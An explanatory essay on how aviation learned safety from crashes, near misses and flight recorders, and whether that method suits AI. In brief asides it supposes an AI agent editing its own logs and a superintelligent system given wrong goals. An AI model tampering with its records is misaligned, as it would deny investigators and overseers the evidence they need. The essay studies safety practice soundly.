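# Safety learned from crashes in aviation and medicine as a template for AI

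## How industries learn safety from accidents, and why the method is proposed for AI

Accident learning means making a technology safer by investigating its failures and applying the resulting fixes wherever people use it. In commercial aviation, the standard example, investigators work out why an airliner crashed, and the regulator then orders a change to every aircraft of that type or to the training of every crew. Anesthesia and nuclear power use versions of the same method. Some people now propose it for artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others reply that the method worked in aviation only because of conditions that advanced AI does not meet.

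### The sequence

In *Reaching the Next Level of Aviation Safety*, Nicholas Sabatini (2008), then head of safety at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, described the method: "We lose one. We investigate. We learn what happened." In full, the method has six steps: a failure occurs, evidence of it survives, investigators find a cause, somebody chooses a fix, the fix reaches every unit in service, and later accident rates show whether it worked.

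In accidents called controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground without realizing how close it is. On December 1, 1974, a Boeing 727 hit a hill this way about 35 miles northwest of Washington's Dulles airport. One causal factor was the lack of any system to warn the crew, and in 1975 the FAA required such a system on all commercial aircraft with more than 30 seats. Until then, Sabatini writes, US passenger airlines had averaged two fatal accidents of this kind a year. *Analyzing aviation safety*, a 2013 review by Oster, Strong and Zorn, found that warning devices had almost eliminated such accidents among the aircraft that carry them. But the fix spread slowly, and a US rule did not extend a more advanced version to turbine aircraft with as few as six passenger seats until March 2005.

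Engineers test aircraft at great length to find faults before anyone dies. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that tests alone cannot show that an airliner is reliable enough. The FAA wants each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for more than a billion flight-hours, on average, before it fails. A single test unit would have to run for over 114,000 years to demonstrate that. Tests also reproduce real conditions imperfectly. For example, engineers fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into running engines, but specialists still dispute which birds to use, how many and at what speed. According to Downer, the industry knows that a new airliner is reliable mainly from its experience with earlier, very similar airliners, which have flown for decades and whose problems engineers have corrected.

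Under the Chicago Convention's international rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention?* However, the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), looked at investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that states had completed only 63% of the reports as the convention requires.

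### Accidents, near misses and exposure

The vocabulary comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. Malta's accident investigation bureau reprints the main terms in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*. An accident is an event that does serious harm. Under ICAO's definition, someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains major damage or goes missing. An incident is any event that affects or could affect safety, although ICAO excludes accidents from the term. A near miss is an incident that could have done serious harm but did not. ICAO calls this a "serious incident" and says the difference from an accident "lies only in the result".

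Near misses matter more as accidents become rarer, because a safe industry has few crashes left to study. They are also harder to see than crashes. Some are obvious. Reviewing Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* for an LSE blog, Downer recalls a Boeing 747 that cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in fog in 1989, sending guests screaming into the street. But an air traffic controller who almost confuses two call signs may leave no trace. Sometimes the warnings are on file but nobody has read them. After an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 and crashed, FAA analysts searched 5.4 million incident records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway departures by commercial carriers over 20 years. They then identified features the airports shared, such as a short distance between terminal and runway.

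Bounded damage is harm limited enough that society, the industry and the investigators survive to apply the lesson. The deadliest airline accident of 2025 killed 260 people, which was a catastrophe for them and their families but well within that bound. Exposure is the amount of use over which analysts count failures, measured in units such as flights, miles or conversations.

How safe a flight appears depends on the unit used to measure accident rates. Oster and colleagues reproduce Boeing figures for 2002–2011 in which cruise takes up 57% of the time on a typical 90-minute flight and accounts for 11% of fatal accidents. Final approach and landing take up 4% of the time and account for 36%. Because the danger comes mostly with each takeoff and landing, a rate per mile makes long flights look safer than short ones, regardless of the airline.

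### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, avoids that problem by counting passenger boardings. He estimates the chance that a person with a boarding pass for a flight will die on it. He and Jan Reig Torra updated the estimates in 2024. The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide series, which includes deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

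| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, or roughly 7% a year, halving every decade. The initial risk was already far lower than in aviation's early years. In 1929 commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown, and Downer calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

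ICAO reports 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 95 accidents the year before. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed so many people. That is 78 deaths per billion passengers carried, or one per 12.8 million, which is close to Barnett's figure for 2018–2022, though the two measures differ slightly. The rise is weak evidence that progress has stopped, because annual deaths vary widely. Air travel deaths went from 12 in 2017 to 473 in 2018, and Barnett told MIT News, when an earlier edition of his figures came out, that decades are a better guide than years.

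IATA's figures for 2025 differ, with 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, and 394 deaths on board. IATA uses its own definition of an accident and includes unscheduled flights. Its fatal accident rate has also fallen over longer periods, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Safety gains are uneven across countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 a passenger in the weakest group ran 36.5 times the risk per boarding of a passenger in the strongest. Barnett remarks that the weaker countries could in theory catch up faster by applying lessons others have already learned. Poor investigation may be part of the problem, though reports improve safety only if someone acts on them. African states completed only 19% of their accident reports, by IATA's count, and African airlines have the highest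 accident rate of any region. But the former Soviet states of the Commonwealth of Independent States completed the highest share, 81%, and their airlines still had nearly twice the world's average accident rate over the past five years.

### What else made flying safer

We cannot attribute the whole fall to investigators. Barnett says that his figures do not show what caused it, and suggests only that it was probably a mix of better technology, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA.

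Much of aviation's safety technology came from sources other than the study of accidents. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025) recounts how civil aviation adopted turbine engines, pressurized cabins and radar, which air forces had gained during the Second World War. Pressurized aircraft could cruise above most of the weather and the mountains, while radio beacons and instrument landing systems helped crews find the runway in cloud. Sabatini notes that many people call the jet the biggest single improvement in airline safety, and his figures support that view. Between 1946 and 1958, before jets, engine trouble caused an average of 4.5 major accidents and 50 deaths a year among US airlines. In the 20 years before 2008, it caused two fatal accidents among US airline jets.

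In Boeing's statistics, which cover only commercial jets, the rate of fatal accidents fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969. The switch from propellers to jets therefore does not fully explain the improvement either. Later generations of aircraft brought further gains. Airbus, in *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*, links a lower rate of loss-of-control accidents to fly-by-wire controls, in which computers keep the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus has an interest in this comparison between generations because it sells most of the aircraft in the best-performing one.

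The effects of equipment and investigation are hard to separate. Sabatini traces collision-avoidance systems, terrain warnings and wind-shear radar to the accidents that led the industry to adopt them. Oster and colleagues list careful investigation as a major contributor to safety, along with more reliable engines, flight simulators, weather forecasting and air traffic management. None of these sources includes an estimate of how much investigation contributed. Most likely, war and engineering supplied much of the hardware, while the industry learned from its crashes what to install, where, and how to train people to use it.

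### The proposal for AI and the main objection

*What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, published in October 2024, proposes applying aviation's approach to AI. James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, compares AI companies with the early players in aviation because each works on safety by itself, mostly after something has gone wrong. His model is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labor and government bodies formed in 1997 to look for hazards in shared data. Its members agreed not to compete on safety. An AI counterpart would bring together companies, regulators and academics. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe outputs to both the company and the shared body, which would search the pooled reports and system data for early signs of danger. Higgins acknowledges that this may not be the ultimate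 solution. OpenAI is already guided by a related idea, iterative deployment, which *How we think about safety and alignment* defends. Under this approach, developers release AI systems in successive steps so that they can use what they learn from one step to make corrections in the next.

The main objection is more than twenty years older. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished disasters that people can recover from, however terrible, from those that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. World wars and the Chernobyl disaster belong to the first group, and humanity has learned to manage such dangers by trial and error. The second group offers "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must foresee the danger and act before it arrives. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine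 whose makers gave it the wrong goals. If an AI system could fail that badly, developers would have to succeed on the first critical attempt, because nobody would be left to investigate a failure.

### Conditions for learning from accidents

Both sides can accept aviation's safety record, but they disagree about whether AI resembles an airliner in the ways that made that record possible. Downer names three: long service experience, designs that change little, and a habit of studying failures for lessons. He doubts that other industries can reproduce the result, because anyone with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning. There are seven requirements when compared against the six steps of the sequence.

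- Bounded damage. Without it the sequence ends at the first step.
- Recoverable evidence. Airlines and governments have spent years searching ocean floors for wreckage, because a cause that investigators cannot establish is one that engineers cannot reliably remove.
- A stable design, so that experience with old units predicts the behavior of new ones. Aircraft makers waited until air forces had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. Nuclear reactors differ so much from one another that a lesson from one may mean little for the next.
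- Faults that do not adapt. A worn part does not change its behavior because mechanics have started to inspect it. An adaptive adversary, such as a hijacker, studies the new defense and looks for a way around it.
- Enough exposure. Rare faults appear only after a great deal of use, and a change in the accident rate means little when there are few flights to count.
- Shared reports. An airline that has never had a particular near miss can learn from one that has, provided that people report it in the first place. Higgins stresses that aviation workers can report anonymously and without punishment, and that many would otherwise keep quiet.
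- An incentive or the power to apply fixes. The market may not supply enough of the first. Oster and colleagues cite work by the economist Ian Savage, who found that airlines struggle to convey differences in safety and that passengers will not pay extra for improvements they cannot perceive. The FAA could order ground warnings in 1975 whether or not passengers asked for them.

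## The Comet crashes of 1954: finding a cause from wreckage and recorders

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. Within two years of its first scheduled flight, two Comets fell into the Mediterranean in good weather, and at first no one could explain why. British investigators found the cause by raising wreckage from the seabed and by making a third Comet fail on the ground.

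To carry a worthwhile payload, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air inside the cabin therefore pushed outwards at 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual. Each flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin once. Repeated loading can cause metal fatigue, in which a part cracks and eventually breaks under a load it could easily bear a single time.

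According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and de Havilland tested sections of the Comet's cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the regulator both believed that a cabin that survived this test would not later fail from fatigue. In 1953, when draft rules began to call for repeated loading tests as well, de Havilland put a front section of the cabin through about 18,000 cycles before a fatigue crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

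### Two losses and a return to service

On January 10, 1954, Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. About 20 minutes later, as it approached 27,000 feet, a radio message from its crew to another airliner stopped mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near Elba, and all 35 people on board died.

British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, suspended its Comet services at once. A committee drawn from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, then listed every cause it could think of: vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty flying controls, fatigue in the wing, weak window panels and engine fire. It thought fire the most likely. Engineers modified the aircraft to guard against each of these. They took precautions against fatigue only in the wing, because the 18,000 test cycles had seemed to show that the cabin was safe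 from it. A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, told the minister that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, but that "everything humanly possible" had been done. Passenger flights resumed on March 23, when the navy had raised only part of the wreckage.

Sixteen days later G-ALYY, which South African Airways was flying from Rome to Cairo, crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. It too had been near the top of its climb. BOAC stopped flying Comets that day, and by April 12 the minister had withdrawn the type's certificate of airworthiness.

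The Court of Inquiry later blamed nobody for the Comet's return to service. That was fair by the standards of the time, since airlines in Britain and elsewhere did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident. But fixing every suspected cause protects passengers only if the real cause is among them. The committee included the people who knew the Comet best, and they shared the mistaken belief about the cabin.

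A crash in May 1953 may have been an earlier warning. A Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta, and an Indian court attributed the loss to gusts or to the pilot's handling. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that the Indian inquiry also recommended a closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first. The FAA groups this crash with the fatigue failures, but the court's finding is still the official cause.

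### The water tank

After the Naples crash the government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research center at Farnborough. Director Sir Arnold Hall and his staff were struck by how alike the two crashes were. The modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many other explanations. On April 18 Hall ordered a repeated-loading test of a complete cabin, as one of several lines of inquiry.

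The test used G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. Engineers built a tank around the fuselage, filled both with water, and then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Each pressure cycle represented one flight, and rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. Compressed air would have made the failure as violent as a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence of where it began. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin filled with it tears rather than explodes, and engineers can repair it and test it again. Submerging the whole fuselage kept the weight of the water inside from distorting the result.

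Testing began in early June. After 1,830 cycles in the tank, the cabin split from the corner of a window. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, which showed that it had been open for several cycles before it suddenly spread.

| Cabin | Cycles in service | Cycles in tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | – | Broke up near Elba |
| G-ALYY | 900 | – | Lost near Naples |
| G-ALYU | 1,230 | 1,830 | Split at a window corner |
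| De Havilland's test section | – | about 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner |

A Comet cabin could therefore fail after 3,060 cycles instead of 18,000. That was still more than twice the age of G-ALYP and more than three times the age of G-ALYY, and the regulator's side raised this gap at the public hearings. The Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reported the cross-examination of Percy Walker, Farnborough's head of structures. Walker agreed that the tank test had produced no failure before the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. Counsel asked whether that test alone would have led him to expect a failure at 2,700 hours, roughly the age of the Naples aircraft. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail so early if 3,000 flights was a fair estimate of the average life.

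Farnborough answered that nobody knew whether the Comet tested in the tank had an average lifespan. Structures built to the same drawings differ slightly in the thickness of the metal and the fit of the rivets. Experience suggested that, under high stress, the longest-lived would last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. The lifespans of the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three. The tank test also left out vibration and the jolts of takeoff and landing, so Walker estimated that its 3,060 cycles might correspond to about 2,500 in service.

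### From a possible cause to a finding

Fatigue was now a possible cause, but investigators still had to show that it had happened to G-ALYP. The navy had been searching off Elba since January with grabs, an observation chamber and underwater television, which nobody had used for this purpose before. By the end of August it had recovered about 70% of the structure, and staff at Farnborough fitted the pieces of fuselage together.

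The tank result suggested that some large pieces of the cabin had been thrown clear when it burst, but the main wreckage lay in a surprisingly small area. So in July the search moved back along the flight path towards Rome, where the water was so deep that trawling was the only workable method. On August 12 an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows for radio aerials. The tears in the metal spread from the rear window, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one of that window's corners.

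Other evidence showed that the cabin broke up before the wings. Flying pieces of the cabin had left paint and scratches on the wings in a pattern that could have formed only while the wings were still whole. Italian pathologists had found injuries from explosive decompression. Investigators at Farnborough released wooden models that came apart in the suspected way, and the pieces fell as the real ones seemed to have fallen.

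The investigators treated other possible causes the same way. All four engines had cracked or broken turbine hubs, which might have suggested an engine failure. De Havilland's engine company reproduced the damage by hanging a running engine from a pivot and letting it swing, which meant the hubs had broken when the wing pitched suddenly nose-down after the break-up. Bruno Jablonsky, a plastics manufacturer, argued that the glue holding the cabin's stiffeners to its skin had failed. The Court rejected this because the glue had served well in other aircraft and showed no sign of weakness in G-ALYU before or after the test.

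The Court adopted Tye's reasoning. He said the tank test showed that fatigue was possible, and that fatigue became the most probable cause if investigators were confident they had eliminated everything else. The Court found that fatigue had burst G-ALYP's cabin. It had the same experts and tank results for G-ALYY, but that aircraft's wreckage lay more than 3,000 feet down and could not be recovered. Without the wreckage, the Court said only that the same cause was "at least possible".

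Tests in the tank had also shown why de Havilland's fatigue test was misleading. Strain gauges on G-ALYU indicated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the window, while the metal's ultimate strength was about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches near the corner. Before the fatigue test, de Havilland had put the same cabin section under double pressure to prove its strength. This should have raised the stress at the window's edge to 86,000 and broken the metal. Instead, the metal there stretched slightly and permanently, so normal pressure strained it less afterwards. This made the section last longer than any Comet in service. The Court called this at least a partial explanation, because the stiff bulkheads that closed off the section may also have altered the stresses.

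The minister accepted every recommendation, and according to Hansard (1955), future pressurized aircraft would generally have to pass a tank test. From 1956, according to the FAA, British rules required repeated loading of a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. De Havilland thickened the Comet's skin and redesigned its windows, but the aircraft did not return to airline service until 1958, in a new version, and by then other manufacturers had entered the market. Later tests suggested that window shape was not the only problem. In the Comet 2, which had rounded windows, the cracks began at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

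### Flight recorders

Neither Comet carried a recorder, so investigators had no account of the last minutes except a broken radio message. This bothered David Warren, a fuel chemist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratory who took part in the Comet investigations. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* describes how Warren thought of installing a pocket wire recorder, bought for copying jazz records, in the cockpit. By about 1958, a prototype could store four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings, recording over the oldest material as it went.

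Few people wanted the cockpit voice recorder. Australia's air force predicted it would record "more expletives than explanations", and the pilots' federation objected to it as surveillance. In June 1960 a Fokker airliner crashed at Mackay in Queensland, killing 29 people, and the board of inquiry could not establish the cause. It recommended recorders for all airliners, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory.

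US regulators had wanted a data recorder since the early 1940s, but twice withdrew the requirement because no suitable device existed. Dennis Grossi of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, gives the history in *Aviation Recorder Overview* (2006). A 1957 rule finally required large airliners flying above 25,000 feet to record altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. Voice recorders followed in 1966 and 1967. The first data recorders scratched lines on metal foil that moved six inches an hour, so a whole accident might occupy a tenth of an inch. Many sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where impact and fire destroyed them. This experience led regulators to move the recorder to the tail and raise the shock it had to survive from 100 times the force of gravity to 1,000.

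Under the standard given in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020), a recorder must now survive an impact of 3,400 g, an hour at 1,100°C, ten hours at 260°C and a month under 20,000 feet of water. An underwater beacon sends a signal for 90 days. The armor protects only the memory, so the rest of the box may be wrecked.

Airliners carry two kinds of recorder. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude, the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movement of the control surfaces. New aircraft must record at least 88 of these, and an Airbus A380 records more than 2,800. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech, radio calls, alarms, clicks and engine noise. Specialists can often use the noises to work out engine speed or when someone moved a lever. Investigators can usually tell from the data what the aircraft did, and the sound helps them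 explain why the crew acted as it did.

### Air France 447

The value of having both became clear after Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French investigation bureau, knew from automatic maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by satellite that its airspeed readings had become inconsistent. Investigators suspected the pitot probes, small tubes on the outside of the aircraft that sense airspeed and can be blocked by ice crystals. European regulators ordered airlines to replace some of the probes that summer. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and flown on safely, so ice could not be the whole explanation.

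Searchers found the wreckage in April 2011, about 3,900 meters down, and raised both recorders in May. The data showed that the probes had indeed iced over and the autopilot had disconnected, but also that the readings soon recovered. Meanwhile, one of the pilots had pulled the nose up and kept pulling. The aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and then fell for about three and a half minutes with its engines running. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but nobody on the voice recording identified the stall. The warning also cut out at very low indicated speeds and could return when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

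The inquiry's main subject shifted from a sensor to how pilots understand and handle an aircraft when its automation returns control to them. The BEA called for training in high-altitude manual flying and stall recovery. New probes alone would have made the triggering event rarer but left crews just as unprepared for it.

Finding the evidence had taken almost two years. A beacon's signal usually carries no more than two or three kilometers through water, according to *Black box flight recorders*, a fact sheet from Australia's ATSB, so a receiver near the surface would have had difficulty detecting one at that depth. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Finding Alternatives* that the cost and difficulty of such searches led the NTSB to ask the FAA for better ways to locate wreckage and recover the data.

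### Annex 13 and the NTSB

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets the rules for international investigations. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry or delegates it. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send an accredited representative. After the Comet crash off Elba, Italy similarly handed the inquiry to Britain, and two Italian officials took part.

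The Comet court had to decide whether anyone's negligence had caused the accident. It found that no one's had, because de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice. Under Annex 13, any proceedings over blame or liability should now be separate from the safety investigation. Engineers and crews have less reason to withhold information if their statements are used only to prevent another accident. The protection is incomplete because courts still hold their own proceedings. In 2022, Air France and Airbus stood trial in Paris for manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447.

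The NTSB comes close to being a fully independent investigator, meaning one that can compel evidence and does not operate, make or regulate the system that failed. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticize the FAA freely. It can issue subpoenas, inspect wreckage and records, and hold public hearings. US law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

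The NTSB relies on companies for much of its expertise. Under its party system, it invites the airline, the manufacturers and the unions to join the fact-finding, and the FAA takes part by law. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause. The group that transcribes a voice recording usually includes people from the airline, the manufacturers, the unions and the FAA, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. Congress forbids the agency to release the audio itself, which partly answers the objection that Australian pilots raised in the 1950s.

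This arrangement has a weakness, because the company that knows most about a failed part may also have the most to lose from the finding, as De Havilland did in 1954. Its engineers helped build the tank and repaired G-ALYU for further tests, but they disputed Farnborough's stress figures at first. The arrangement worked because Farnborough controlled the test and the wreckage and could check the company's claims. Without the company's help, the work would have been slower and probably worse.

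The NTSB can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. According to Grossi, the FAA declined for years to require better recorders, mainly citing cost. The FAA changed the rules in 1987 and 1988, after a series of prominent accidents. In 1998 both recorders on Swissair Flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia. In March 1999 the FAA agreed to require a backup power supply for recorders and promised a proposal by the end of that summer, but did not publish it until 2005. The NTSB has also long wanted cameras in cockpits. On its *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* page, it complains that the FAA has cited privacy, security and cost as reasons not to require them.

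Internationally, the process often fails earlier, because states don't publish a final report. They should normally issue a preliminary report within about 30 days and a final one within a year, but ICAO cannot force them to publish. The Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that IATA's safety director, Mark Searle, said in November 2026 that states publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under Annex 13, and that he saw no sign of improvement. At the time, it was unclear when India would publish its final report on the Air India crash of June 2025, and China had still not published one on a China Eastern crash of 2022. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation said that investigating bodies usually cite a shortage of experts, but that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect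 someone crashed the aircraft deliberately.

People can still learn from a crash when no final report is published. Manufacturers and foreign investigators take part in the inquiry from the start, and regulators can act on what they learn, as they did with the pitot probes three years before the BEA's final report. Airlines that take no part in the inquiry lose the most, because they have to wait for a report that may never be published.

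### Why the cause could be found

The Comet inquiry was difficult, but it helped that the cause was metal fatigue, which engineers had studied for about a century. They knew that a part under higher stress breaks after fewer cycles. They also knew that this relationship holds as well in a tank at Farnborough as at 27,000 feet, so a tank test in June could explain a crash in January.

The investigators could also repeat the failure. After G-ALYU's cabin first split in the tank, de Havilland repaired it so that Farnborough could fit strain gauges and pressurise it again. G-ALYU shared its design with the lost aircraft. If each Comet had been substantially different, the tank tests would have applied only to G-ALYU.

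Finally, nothing in the Comet's cabin could alter the evidence of its failure. The roof panel lay on the seabed for seven months and still carried the marks of the crack when it came up in a net. Flight recorders are a little less secure because people can switch them off. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB discussed the need to protect them against both deliberate and accidental deactivation. Protecting the record would be harder still with an AI agent that could edit its own logs.

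## TWA Flight 514: reporting near misses without punishment

People in the aviation industry already knew about the danger before TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington in December 1974, whereas the Comet investigators had to raise wreckage from the seabed to learn what was wrong with the aircraft. Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, survived and reported it, but the warning went only to other United pilots.

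The crash of Flight 514, a Boeing 727, led the FAA to require ground-proximity warnings. The flight was bound for Washington National Airport, but snow had stopped landings there and the captain diverted to Dulles. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles out. The captain said, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," and the first officer began to descend.

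An altitude of 1,800 feet was safe only much closer to the airport. The approach chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet over the hills, but its side view began six miles from the airport and showed only 1,800. During the descent, the captain noticed the higher figure. The crew discussed it and concluded that their clearance had lifted the restriction. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from Dulles according to the FAA, or 35 according to Sabatini. All 92 people on board died.

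Pilots had grown used to radar controllers guiding them, and this crew expected the controller to mention any altitude limit they needed. The controller thought the flight was navigating for itself and so was responsible for staying clear of the ground. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed the crew's decision to descend first. It also criticized the FAA, which had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood these terms differently and had not resolved the confusion.

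### The warning that stayed inside United

The United crew had also descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, but missed the mountain. After landing they went over the approach, realized what they had done and told their company. They could report it safely because United had recently set up an internal program for anonymous reports.

United investigated the event and arranged with the Dulles tower for controllers to clear flights for this approach at about 30 miles and watch them on radar when they had time. United also warned its pilots in a notice that a clearance for the approach would "generally put the flight crew on their own". It saw no need to send the FAA any recommendations. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says the FAA "was notified of the circumstances". Both accounts may be right, since the FAA ran the tower. Six weeks later, despite the arrangement with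 the tower, a controller cleared Flight 514 at 44 miles.

The NTSB praised United's program but called it "most unfortunate" that nobody had reported the incident openly, which would have let others investigate it and spread the warning. *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, a page from US Deadly Events, reproduces the board's comment.

### How the reporting system works

In the spring of 1975 the FAA announced a voluntary reporting program for the whole industry. It soon decided the program would work better if someone else received the reports, and in August it made an agreement with NASA, the US space agency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA, opened on April 15, 1976. It uses confidential reporting, in which people tell a trusted third party about errors and near misses, and the system protects their identity and shields them from some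 punishment. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms.

Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists 8,846 reports received in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of them, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Controllers sent only 266, but they also have their own reporting program.

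NASA receives the reports because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates. A pilot who has just descended too early therefore has good reason not to tell the FAA. NASA knows aviation and cannot punish anyone. Its analysts are active or retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

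The reports are confidential rather than anonymous. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so an analyst can call for more information. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter, keeping no copy. An analyst also deletes anything else that might identify the reporter or others involved. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached this confidentiality.

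Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA will not ask NASA for reports that identify people, and will not use any report as evidence against them. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still put the violation on record, but it will waive the fine or suspension under these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
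- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. The returned strip is that proof.

The promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA with the reporter's name still on them, and sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA. The system therefore protects people whose honest mistakes did not cause an accident, such as the United crew.

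Once analysts have removed the names, they alert the FAA and other organizations that can act on urgent hazards. These alerts carry no legal force. NASA issued 36 in February 2026, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. NASA also publishes some of the other reports in a monthly newsletter and a public database, and researchers use them to study problems such as fatigue and runway errors.

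NASA says the reports contributed to several changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation during critical phases of flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Other industries, including railroads, fire services and hospitals, have copied the idea.

### What the reports cannot measure

ASRS received 2,568 reports in March 1996 and more than three times as many in February 2026, although flying became much safer in between. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it also depends on how much people fly, how many know about the system and how willing they are to use it.

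NASA warns that near midair collisions may seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there know more about ASRS. It cannot measure such biases, and says the number of reports is only a minimum for how often something happens. The waiver probably adds another bias, since people have more reason to report an event when they think they broke a rule.

Voluntary reports are good for identifying a hazard and learning how people get into it. One clear account from the United crew would have been enough to warn TWA. To learn how common a hazard is, or whether a fix has reduced it, analysts need a record that does not depend on people choosing to report, and a measure of exposure to compare it with.

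### The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

By 2025 the US had records of near misses, but they did not prevent a collision. On the evening of January 29, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river that passed under the approach to runway 33. It was at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit. Even at that limit, a helicopter along the eastern bank would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

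NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the agency's analysis of the DCA midair collision two weeks after the agency voted on the cause. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) listed the records of earlier close encounters between helicopters and airplanes around the airport.

| Record | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85, or about 18 a year |
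| FAA system that flags risky traffic automatically | October 2021 – December 2024 | About 390 a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
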